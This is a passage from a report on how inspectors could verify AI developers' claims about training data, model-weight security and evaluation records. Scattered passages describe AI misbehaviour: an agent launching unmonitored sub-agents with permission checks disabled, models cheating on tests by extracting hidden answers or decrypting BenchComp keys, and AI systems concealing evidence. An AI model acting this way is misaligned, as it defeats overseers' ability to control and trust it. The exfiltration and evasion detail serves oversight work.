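Undeclared data is much harder to detect, because the inspector can't test the model on documents that the developer hasn't provided. Choi and colleagues simulated this by adding data to a single segment, either 50% more text from the same source or computer code amounting to 5% of the segment. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but the weights had moved further than expected, and re-running the segment exposed the difference. If the example developer saved 1,000 checkpoints, 5% of one segment would be 2.5 billion tokens, or about 2.5 million documents, and a dangerous collection could be far smaller than that.

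The protocol would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so it can't detect individual copyright violations. A developer could also hide the unusual movement in the weights by skipping some declared documents to make room for secret ones. It might edit the weights slightly by hand, or secretly lower the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of documents changes the weights. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

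Later research supports the idea behind the memorisation test but has not removed these weaknesses. In Banaei and colleagues' OLMo 2 experiment, a document's effect on the model had fallen to 68% of its peak after another 1,000 to 2,000 weight updates, and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The peak was about three-quarters lower for documents used near the end of that stage, when the learning rate was low. Inspectors should ask developers to keep checkpoints from throughout the run, because the finished model holds much weaker evidence about documents used early on.

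In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still listed data and code designed to make a re-run misleading as an unsolved problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips could produce verifiable reports of the data used in training while keeping the data private. The chips would have to withstand tampering by their owner.

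### Testing the finished model

When the records are missing or unreliable, the inspector can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to work out whether a particular text was in its training data. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and training on the text usually raises those probabilities. But a model also assigns high probabilities to simple or conventional writing that it never trained on. A better method compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model trained without the text.

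Many studies have overstated how well this works. They compared documents from before a model's training cut-off with documents published afterwards, which also differ in topic and style. Das and colleagues, cited by Banaei and colleagues, found that simple classifiers that didn't use the model could outperform published methods on several of these tests. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) also calls for better benchmarks.

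Banaei and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment on the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents with similar length, source and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training, replacing some of the original data with the chosen documents. They used the Allen Institute's own run as the reference, which had the same data in the same order apart from the insertions.

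The main results concern 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document was new to the model and the researchers inserted it once. They measured how often each method scored a document used in training above one that wasn't, where guessing would give 50%. Methods without a reference model reached at most 57%. Using the Allen Institute's run as the reference raised this to 77%. But an inspector needs few false alarms, and when the researchers set the threshold to flag only 1% of unused documents, the basic comparison identified 3.8% of the documents used in training and an improved version identified 8.8%.

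Results were better for some kinds of text. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic comparison detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. The detection rate for papers rose with repetition, from about 6% of those inserted once to 14% of those inserted twice, 41% at four times and 79% at eight. These last four percentages are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs.

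Even a 1% rate of false alarms is too high when few of the suspected documents were in the training data. If only one document in 500 was in the data, more than 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding a handful of hazardous papers that the example developer may have used once each.

It works much better for collections. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the training data included a set of documents, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test required 14 pairs when the reference was a separately trained model that used the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the published checkpoint from before this stage of training. An inspector could use this approach to test whether a developer had trained on a publisher's archive, provided the publisher had similar articles that the developer could not have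 used.

Those similar articles are essential because training on some documents also makes a model better at predicting related ones. In the experiment, training on the other papers improved the model's predictions of scientific papers left out of the data. This improvement was larger than the one the inserted papers got from being included themselves. Without a comparison group from the same field, an inspector could mistake a model trained on similar papers for one trained on these particular papers.

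Most of the evidence survives later training. About 89% of the average effect remained after the researchers put both models through the procedure that turns OLMo 2 into a chatbot. It is unclear how far the results apply to the example developer's model, which has 1,000 times as many parameters. Choi and colleagues found stronger temporary memorisation in larger models, so detection might be easier, but training a close reference model would cost far more. If the suspect data came late in training, the developer could reduce the cost by repeating only the last stage.

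### Inspections ordered by courts

Copyright lawsuits against OpenAI provide some of the best-documented examples of outsiders inspecting a developer's training data. In 2024, OpenAI agreed with authors including Sarah Silverman and Paul Tremblay to let their representatives view the data in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters. According to Futurism, this was the first time OpenAI had let an outside party see it. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge in California adopted the arrangement, under which the representatives would use a computer with no connection to the internet or other networks.

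*OpenAI ordered to turn over “English Colang Dataset” to book authors* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its "English Colang" dataset, which was apparently too hard to navigate under the rules for the inspection room. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (Debevoise, 2025) adds that the order covered the complete dataset in its original format. The judge let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical details out of the public record, and told the parties to agree on stronger security.

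The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), from the authors' cases, contains related rules for viewing source code. Visitors must give five business days' notice and the names of everyone attending. They work on a computer with no network connection, normally between 8:30 am and 6 pm on weekdays, and must leave phones, cameras and storage devices outside. They may type notes on a separate computer but may not copy any code into them. The company may watch from outside the room to prevent copying. Visitors who want to use their own search software must supply it seven days ahead, and the company can't unreasonably refuse to install it. They can request printouts of up to 50 consecutive pages. In March 2025 the parties were still negotiating separate rules for training data.

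The news publishers' case against OpenAI in New York shows how an on-site search of training data can go wrong. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it had no tools for searching its training datasets efficiently. It offered the publishers, including *The New York Times*, a "sandbox", a controlled environment where they could search the data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. In a July 2026 motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, the publishers say that there were nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI refused to install some software and shut down searches that were still running (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

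The publishers' legal teams had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data on two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) when OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and results on one of them on 14 November 2024. According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly deleted evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (2024), OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers couldn't use them to work out where their articles appeared in the training data. The publishers' lawyers told the court that they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. An inspector could avoid this kind of loss by saving results each day to storage that the developer holds but can't alter without the inspector's agreement.

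The publishers spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. In the motion, they allege that OpenAI had been able to search the training data for their articles all along, and had done so before the sandbox opened. They base this on an OpenAI employee's testimony in April 2026, much of which is blacked out in the public version of the motion. OpenAI had told the court that its earlier analysis, called Project Giraffe, was meant to answer a different but closely related question. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on the motion. If the allegation is true, the publishers could have saved months by finding out reliably, at the start, which searches OpenAI's staff had already run.

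Access to a machine also didn't guarantee that the publishers would find what was on it. For months they asked for a dataset of 78 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence of whether the chatbot reproduced their articles, and OpenAI opposed the request. According to the publishers, OpenAI told them in May 2026 that the dataset, which they had not recognised, had been on the training-data machine since April 2025. Inspectors need a catalogue that explains what each dataset contains and what staff used it for, as well as permission to open the files.

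The publishers also accuse OpenAI of continuing to delete chat logs after the court ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. OpenAI had publicly opposed the order as a threat to its users' privacy. OpenAI first produced a sample of 20 million conversations with 19 billion redactions, which the magistrate judge called unusable. It later supplied a version with fewer redactions.

The court process showed that outsiders can search a large developer's training data, and that a judge can make the developer run searches or hand over a dataset. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works by November 2026. The judge had not yet decided whether training on such works is fair use, the legal exception OpenAI relies on.

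The publishers had an easier task than an inspector checking for hazardous biology would, because they owned the texts they were looking for and needed only to find matches. But they could not tell from searching the sandbox whether OpenAI had put every dataset there, and no inspection could recover the contents of datasets it had already deleted. To find out what else existed, the publishers had to follow clues in documents and question staff under oath. They first received the name "Giraffe" in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email, and did not get a witness prepared to explain it until 22 months later.

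## Claims about the security of model weights

A claim that model weights are secure means little unless the developer says which attackers they are secure against. A locked server room and a good password policy may stop an amateur but barely delay an intelligence agency. The example developer declares only that 40 named staff can access its weights, so before testing that claim, an inspector has to ask which attackers the developer expects to keep out.

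### Levels of security and what developers claim

The commonly used security scale comes from RAND (2024), a study for which the American research organisation RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, a log of access, a second proof of identity at login |
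| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Central storage, approval by more than one person, software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on output, no personal devices nearby, staged attempts to steal the weights |
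| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND offers these lists as a guide and warns that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A visitor who finds every level 2 measure in place therefore has good grounds to say that the developer has reached level 2, but the same conclusion about level 4 would depend on a disputed list. RAND considered level 5 impossible in 2024.

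The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft standard, and is written as additions to the US government's existing catalogue of security controls. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It assumes an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

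Anthropic has published a claim specific enough to inspect. Its February 2026 risk report described a programme to protect the weights of its stronger models against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The claim excluded state attackers who use new chains of undiscovered software flaws. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. By that definition, the claim would not cover any of the 40 people on the example developer's list. Anthropic's standard, ASL-3, is easy to confuse with RAND's level 3, but RAND's level is also meant to stop disgruntled employees.

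According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by the security blog rud.is, Anthropic kept these exclusions in August and said that no leading AI developer could yet stop the state attackers it excludes. Inspectors should closely question any developer that claims more. Anthropic also listed ten security controls but blacked out the caveats on six, without identifying which six. Inspectors could ask to read those caveats on site. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further than its own claim. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, they include RAND's level 4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

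### Finding the copies

RAND points out that one less secure copy of the weights can undo an otherwise thorough defence, so a visitor should find out how many copies exist before checking how they are protected. The example developer's model has 10¹² parameters, which at two bytes each occupy 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. If the developer kept 1,000 checkpoints from the training run, they take up at least 2,000 terabytes, and the last few dozen would be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. If each rack of 32 accelerators holds the model in memory, 500 racks serving customers hold 500 working copies. Backups and copies at partner companies add to the total.

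Inspectors can ask for the developer's register of model weight copies, then have the storage system list every large file and compare the two. If the developer rents storage, the company that owns it can supply its own list. A file missing from the register may be harmless, such as an old experiment, but it probably lacks the protection that the registered copies have.

Laptops are worth a spot check. *Security*, a 2025 conference talk on data centres and model weights, reported that AI laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines. RAND's level 2 already rules this out. Anthropic lists technical controls that stop anyone from saving weights to storage outside its security perimeter. An inspector can test such a control by asking an engineer to try to save a harmless file, marked as weights, somewhere the rules forbid.

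Copies of the weights at partner companies are harder to inspect. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says partners that run the company's models must have equivalent controls, including access approval, audit logs and penetration tests. An inspector at the developer's offices can read its contract with a partner, but has to visit the partner to find out whether the partner complies.

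### Who can reach them

The permission system is better evidence of who has access to the weights than a typed list of names, though the visitor still has to ask what each account is for. Thousands of employees may use the model, but hardly any of them need to copy the file. RAND's level 3 requires authorised staff to use the weights through software that makes them hard to take. The visitor should therefore ask for two lists, one of people who can run the model and another of people who can read the raw file.

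Anyone who can edit the permission list is effectively on it, since an administrator could add an account at night and remove it by morning. The visitor can check the list's change log for such additions. The visitor can also use the personnel department's record of departures, which is separate from the permission system, to check that the accounts of people who left were closed by their last day.

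Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable. The first group would probably think the 40 people with access at the example developer are too many.

A list of people may also leave out AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with an employee's permissions. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems as a kind of insider threat, but their draft has no measures specific to it. The rud.is summary describes an agent at Anthropic that was working on a cluster with very sensitive resources and started further agents with their permission checks switched off. None of the new agents were monitored, and staff learned of them only because one deleted many other jobs. A visitor should ask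 which of the 40 employees run agents, and whether the agents inherit access to the weights.

Vetting files can show that each person's background was checked before they were given access. The draft standard sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity and includes interviews with the person and their references at the top two. A visitor may see only the date and type of each check, to protect employees' privacy. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company's vetting can ever be good enough against the adversary they consider, and ask whether governments would have to help.

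### Watching a control work

As bank examiners have found, software may allow what a written policy forbids, and a live demonstration can reveal this. Anthropic's rule for access to weights is a good example. An employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. If the example developer had the same rule, the visitor could choose one of the 40 employees and ask for this demonstration:

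1. The employee requests access and nobody approves. The system should refuse.
2. The employee tries to approve the request alone, using a second account if they have one. This should also fail.
3. A colleague approves, and the employee opens the folder that holds the weights.
4. After the permission should have expired, the employee tries to open the folder again.
5. The visitor looks for all four attempts in the central security log, which a different team should keep.

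Two companies could have identically worded policies and still differ at the second step. The demonstration takes an afternoon at most and requires no technical skill beyond reading a log.

A demonstration of the normal access process covers only one route to the weights. Engineers who repair failures at night often have an emergency override, and inspectors should ask to see that used too. In 2025 Anthropic said it was still working to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls, and the same is probably true of any large company. The list of current exceptions, with the reason and expiry date for each, may be the most useful security document on site.

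The visitor can check a random sample of old approvals, as bank examiners do with loans, to see whether people take the rule seriously. If the second person usually approved within five seconds, they can't have read the reason. The rule's strength also depends on who may approve access. If any two of 40 people can do so, there are 780 possible pairs, and any dishonest pair could defeat the rule. The draft standard requires at least one of the two to be a specially vetted custodian. If five of the 40 are custodians, only 185 pairs can approve access.

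The same approach works for other controls:

| Control | What the policy might require | What the visitor can ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors | An employee trying to follow a colleague through |
| Devices | No phones or wireless equipment near the servers | A guard's reaction to a phone, and an unapproved laptop trying to log in |
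| Encryption keys | Keys never leave dedicated hardware | An administrator trying to export a key |
| Software | Only approved programs run | A harmless unapproved program failing to start |
| Alarms | Security staff investigate unusual transfers | A staged transfer, timed until somebody responds |

The developer should know about these tests in advance, but the staff on duty preferably should not, because a guard who expects a visitor with a phone will find it even if they would normally miss it.

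The visitor can compare door records with other logs. If the access log shows an employee working at a terminal in the server room at 10 pm, the badge log should show that employee entering, and the camera footage should show the same person. The draft standard requires two authorised people in such rooms at all times, so a badge log showing only one person in the room would indicate a breach. Companies usually keep video for less time than other records. A company that keeps it for 30 days can't use it to show who entered the building during a training run months earlier. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposed giving outsiders access to tamper-evident cameras and access controls, combined with signed reports from the chips, so that a developer could prove its compliance continuously.

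A visual inspection of equipment can miss unauthorised devices. RAND mentions a cable, on sale for $180, that gives its owner full remote control of a device. A visitor is unlikely to recognise one behind a desk, which is why RAND's level 3 calls for routine, meticulous sweeps for unauthorised devices. The visitor can ask when the last sweep took place and what it found.

Encryption also protects less than the policy may suggest. Chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so a thief who controls a running server might not need the stored key. Some chips can shield their memory from the rest of the machine, but Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in current products. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this protection depends on the server's main processor. Manufacturers' security claims also exclude physical attacks on the chip.

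### Limiting outgoing traffic

Because weights are so large, a developer can delay a thief by restricting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. The example developer's 2 terabytes are 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so the time to send out a full copy is:

time = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ speed in bits per second

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Full copy | Copy compressed to a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|
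| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

The last column matters because a thief might accept a slightly worse model in exchange for a smaller file. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size.

This control is easy to demonstrate. The visitor asks an engineer to send a 10-gigabyte file of random numbers out of the protected network. The transfer takes 80 seconds at 1 gigabit per second and 22 hours at 1 megabit per second, so the visitor can tell within a few minutes which limit applies. The visitor should then repeat the test from many machines at once. If the limit is 1 megabit per second for each machine, 1,000 machines can together send 1 gigabit per second, which is enough to copy the weights out in an afternoon.

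The visitor also needs to know what enforces the limit. An administrator can change a software setting, so both RAND and the draft standard call for a limit built into hardware. Anthropic described its traffic controls as "preliminary" in 2025. In February 2026 it claimed that they made large thefts slower and easier to detect, which is a weaker claim than saying they prevent such thefts. The published description doesn't give the speed, so a visitor would have to ask for it.

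Limiting how fast data can leave protects the weights only if someone notices the theft before a full copy is out. RAND reports that the most advanced intruders usually stay hidden for years. At 1 megabit per second, an intruder who went unnoticed for two years could take almost four full copies. The limit would have to be near 100 kilobits per second to keep a full copy from leaving within five years, and lower to stop a compressed one.

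Such low limits get in the way of selling the model. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second. If the example developer's customers receive a million tokens per second, the connection has to carry 32 megabits per second, enough to send out the weights in under six days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, which some thought extremely useful and compatible with normal business and others thought ineffective and very harmful to it. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their limit depends on the model being much larger than the output that needs to leave, and that a developer needs other controls if it isn't. They suggest reducing the output, for example by removing the model's reasoning before sending an answer. A visitor who sees a strict limit on the research cluster should check whether the customer servers, which hold the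 same weights, have one too.

A limit on network traffic doesn't stop people from carrying weights out of the building on drives. The draft standard requires encrypted drives for transfers too large for the network, so inspectors should count the drives and compare the drive register with the door records.

A bandwidth limit also does not prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. rud.is reports that Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts. If each were 40 kilobytes, all of them could be sent in under an hour at 1 megabit per second. The methods behind a model can leak even more easily. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which proposes five similar security levels for this know-how, notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

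### Penetration tests and certificates

In a penetration test, a developer authorises specialists to attack its systems and report how far they got. This is stronger evidence than a demonstration because the testers look for routes that the policy doesn't cover. RAND's security level 3 calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the design and code, and permission to act as an insider. Level 4 adds repeated attempts to take the weights.

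Developers can describe very different exercises as penetration tests, so the visitor should read the original report. A test's agreed scope may cover the public website but leave out the training cluster. The report should list each fault the testers found. The visitor can pick a fault that the developer says it has fixed and ask for the same attack to be repeated.

Even a good test that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the weights are secure against a determined state, though it is reasonable evidence that they are secure against criminals with limited time. Five testers working for three weeks put in 15 person-weeks. The adversary in the draft standard, with 1,000 people, would put in about 100,000 person-weeks over two years.

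A SOC 2 Type 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate is good evidence that someone maintains the permission list and investigates incidents, which saves the visitor work. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an independent accountant examines whether the controls a company has described worked over a period, typically between three months and a year. For ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, auditors check that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and keeps reviewing both. Neither requires the company to be able to stop a particular level of attacker, and neither was written with model weights in mind. The visitor should check that the report or certificate covers the systems that hold the weights, and read any exceptions the auditor recorded.

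Anthropic had both by May 2025. In April 2026 it learned that contractors at companies that label its training data had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the access stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed it within a day. The contractors could use the models, but they took no weights and never entered the company's core networks. The case shows that a certified company can miss unauthorised use for weeks, though it doesn't show whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches than others.

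Breaches often start in places that an audit or a site visit is unlikely to reach. RAND cites the break-in at LastPass, which stores customers' passwords. It began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in media software that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. RAND also names Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

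### Thefts that nobody noticed

Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so counting files can't show whether they were stolen. The visitor has to look for traces of copying in access and traffic logs. The logs may not go back far enough, and a theft may be too small to stand out. If 500 terabytes left the network legitimately last year, a full copy of the example developer's weights would have added 0.4%.

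A strict traffic limit also restricts how much data could have left in the past. Suppose the visitor can establish that a limit of 1 megabit per second has been in force since the first checkpoint, 150 days ago. At most 1.6 terabytes can have left through that connection, which is less than a full copy of the weights. A compressed copy could still have left that way, and someone could have carried a copy out on a drive. But this is firmer than most evidence about past theft, which is a good reason to record when the limit took effect and every change to it since.

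A log that shows no alarms is evidence of security only if the alarms were working. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic ran its human-feedback contractors' traffic without the filters that block dangerous biology content. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so reviewers had no flags to examine. The same kind of fault could hide a theft of weights. The staged transfer in the table above tests for this fault, because the visitor knows the transfer should trigger an alarm.

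An intruder who is still inside is harder to find, especially one who can alter the logs. The visitor can ask specialists to compare important machines with a known clean configuration, and can check whether anybody has touched the decoy files that some companies plant to detect intruders. A clean result means only that the specialists found no signs they recognize, and RAND assumes that capable attackers have methods that defenders have never seen.

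The visitor can confirm that the known copies of the weights match the register, and that the available logs contain no unexplained transfer since a stated date. The visitor can examine almost nothing outside the developer's own systems, and a stolen copy may be on a disk in another country without the developer's knowledge.

Inspectors can't verify loyalty, for a similar reason. A background check covers a person's past, and somebody who passed one three years ago may since have run into debt or received a threat. Interviews might reveal a grievance, but a capable spy would prepare for them. Inspectors can at most establish how much damage one disloyal person could do alone. At the example developer, that means finding out which of the 40 people could copy the weights without a second person's help, including through the emergency override.

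## Claims about how evaluations were run

The example developer declares that staff carried out 1,000 evaluation runs before releasing its model. A run is one test given to one version of the model under fixed settings. Suppose the most important run was a hacking test with 200 tasks. The developer reports that the model solved 24 of them, or 12%, and its policy requires stronger safeguards only once the model solves 20%. To check the claim "we tested the model and it passed", an inspector has to split it into parts that each have their own records.

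| Part of the claim | Raw record | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the version it released | Checkpoint hash in the run's settings file | Hash the released weights and compare |
| The model had the declared tasks, tools, effort and number of attempts | Settings file, task files, test code | Read them and repeat part of the test |
| Staff scored the answers correctly | Transcripts, grading code | Score them again and read a sample |
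| The list of runs is complete | Job scheduler log, usage and billing records | Reconcile them with the list |
| The result came before the release decision | Time stamps, minutes of the release meeting | Put them in order |
| The model had no internet access during the test | Network settings, traffic logs | Try to reach the internet from inside |

An inspector can trace a score to its raw records, much as FDA investigators do with a figure in a drug application, but won't have time to do this for every run. The inspector can instead check a random sample, as bank examiners do with loan files. If the developer altered 5% of 1,000 runs, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered run. But a dishonest developer may need to alter only the few runs that matter, and if it altered five, the chance falls to about one in four. The inspector should therefore check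 every run that the release decision relied on and randomly sample the rest.

Inspectors have no agreed standard to check the records against. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that there is no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Some useful practices have developed anyway. Anthropic lists later corrections at the front of its system cards, the documents it publishes with each model, and METR opens many of its summaries with a note on who reviewed the text. An inspector and a developer would still have to agree on what the record of each run should contain, preferably before the developer runs the tests.

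### Matching the tested and released versions

To compare the tested weights with the ones customers use, the inspector asks an engineer to compute the hash of the weights on a server that handles customer requests. Reading the example developer's 2 terabytes of weights at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes. The inspector should pick the server at random, because a developer could keep the tested weights on a machine reserved for visitors.

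If the hashes match, the weights are the same. A mismatch may have an innocent explanation, because developers often compress weights before putting a model into service, which changes the file and so the hash. The inspector can watch staff compress the tested checkpoint and see whether the result matches the released file.

The developer may also have trained the model further after the test. Outside testers often receive an early version because they need time to work. METR (2026) dates its observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release, and elsewhere calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received two early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, according to a system card passage that Ivanov quotes. Testing an early version is not improper, but somebody should repeat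 a few of the tests on the final one to check whether any later training changed the results.

Figures that combine several versions of a model need the same care. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of checking 1,000 randomly chosen test transcripts for signs that the model had deliberately done badly. The transcripts came from several versions, including two partly trained ones. An inspector would want to know how many came from the version released to customers.

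Identical weights also don't guarantee that the tested model gave every answer. When safeguards flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that only a separate log event recorded the switch, so evaluators had to search the logs to tell the two models' answers apart.

### Settings and attempts

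The settings file should record which tools the model had, how many attempts it got at each task, and its effort level, which controls how much it reasons before answering. These settings can change a score a lot. If the model has a 12% chance of solving each task on one attempt, it will solve about 72% of them at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.88¹⁰). The rise in a real test would probably be smaller, because some tasks are too hard however often the model tries. Both figures would be accurate, but someone who saw only the 12% might underestimate what an attacker could do with repeated attempts.

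Developers sometimes get these details wrong by accident. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later it corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one test, from "max" to "high". On 25 June it added that the card had described a grading change for another test, but the published scores came from runs that didn't yet include that change. An inspector who compared the card with the settings files and grading code could have found both errors.

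Repeating a test while the inspector watches is a stronger check than reading the settings. The inspector picks the run, and staff load the checkpoint with the recorded hash and run the recorded code on the same tasks. The score probably won't match exactly. With 200 tasks and a true success rate of 12%, two properly conducted runs could differ by about six percentage points by chance. A repeat score of 15% would be no cause for concern, but 25% would need explaining. Tests that use live web searches are harder to repeat because the web changes.

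Outsiders have limited time to repeat a developer's tests. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It ran a few tests itself and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, or standard tests. An inspector on site could pick ten of these scores at random and trace each one to its transcripts.

### Scoring the answers again

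To check the scoring, the inspector reruns the grading program on the stored transcripts, which should reproduce the reported 24 successes. The inspector also reads some of the transcripts, because the program may be counting the wrong thing. In a test for dangerous abilities, the failures deserve particular attention because a low score lets the developer proceed. If 60 of the 200 tasks ended because a tool crashed, the model solved 24 of the 140 it could properly attempt, which is 17% rather than 12% and much closer to the 20% threshold.

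Apparent successes can be misleading too. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the tests. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
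|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. An inspector with the same transcripts could reproduce all three numbers and still not know which one to believe. The inspector should also ask when staff chose the scoring rule and whether they had already seen the results.

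A corrected score can depend on whether staff repeat the affected tasks or simply mark the answers wrong. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. Anthropic later found more unintended solutions. For the model working alone, staff marked three more answers wrong without repeating the tasks, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For several copies working together, staff repeated 11 tasks with the leaked answers blocked. Eight solutions were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If staff had marked all 11 wrong, it would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

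All these checks depend on the transcripts being genuine. METR has argued that developers should treat logging tools as critical to security because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### Runs left off the list

A sample from the developer's list can't include a run that the developer left off it, so the inspector has to check the list against other records. Suppose the 1,000 declared runs used an average of 200 chip-hours each, or 200,000 in total, but the scheduler log shows that the evaluation team used 280,000 over the same period. The other 80,000 chip-hours would be enough for 400 more runs. Those chip-hours are less than 0.04% of the total for the 90-day training period, so an inspector who checked only total compute would almost certainly overlook them.

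Much of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because runs crash, staff try out new tests, and the same team may evaluate other models. The inspector should look for jobs that used the released model, or a close relative of it, and produced a score that isn't on the list. Staff can also test a model through the service that customers use, without starting a separate job, so the inspector also needs the request logs for staff accounts. If outside firms ran some of the tests, their invoices provide another count of those tests.

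Companies do leave results out. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by the votes of users, who put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. In the run-up to Llama 4's release, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. There was also no guarantee that the version on the public leaderboard was the one the public could use.

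Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. A company can gain more by submitting versions that differ. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

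Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the site. The researchers had no access to the private versions' final scores, so they couldn't calculate how much selection contributed to Llama 4's ranking. To identify those versions, they collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site, including the models' answers about their identity.

An inspector at Meta could have looked for much better evidence, such as a submission log showing each version's name, checkpoint hash, date and score. Staff messages might have shown why the company chose one version to publish. The website's records could have confirmed the number of submissions. The researchers recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three. A developer could apply the same idea to its own evaluations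 by giving an outsider the list of planned runs in advance and accounting for each one afterwards.

### Results and the release decision

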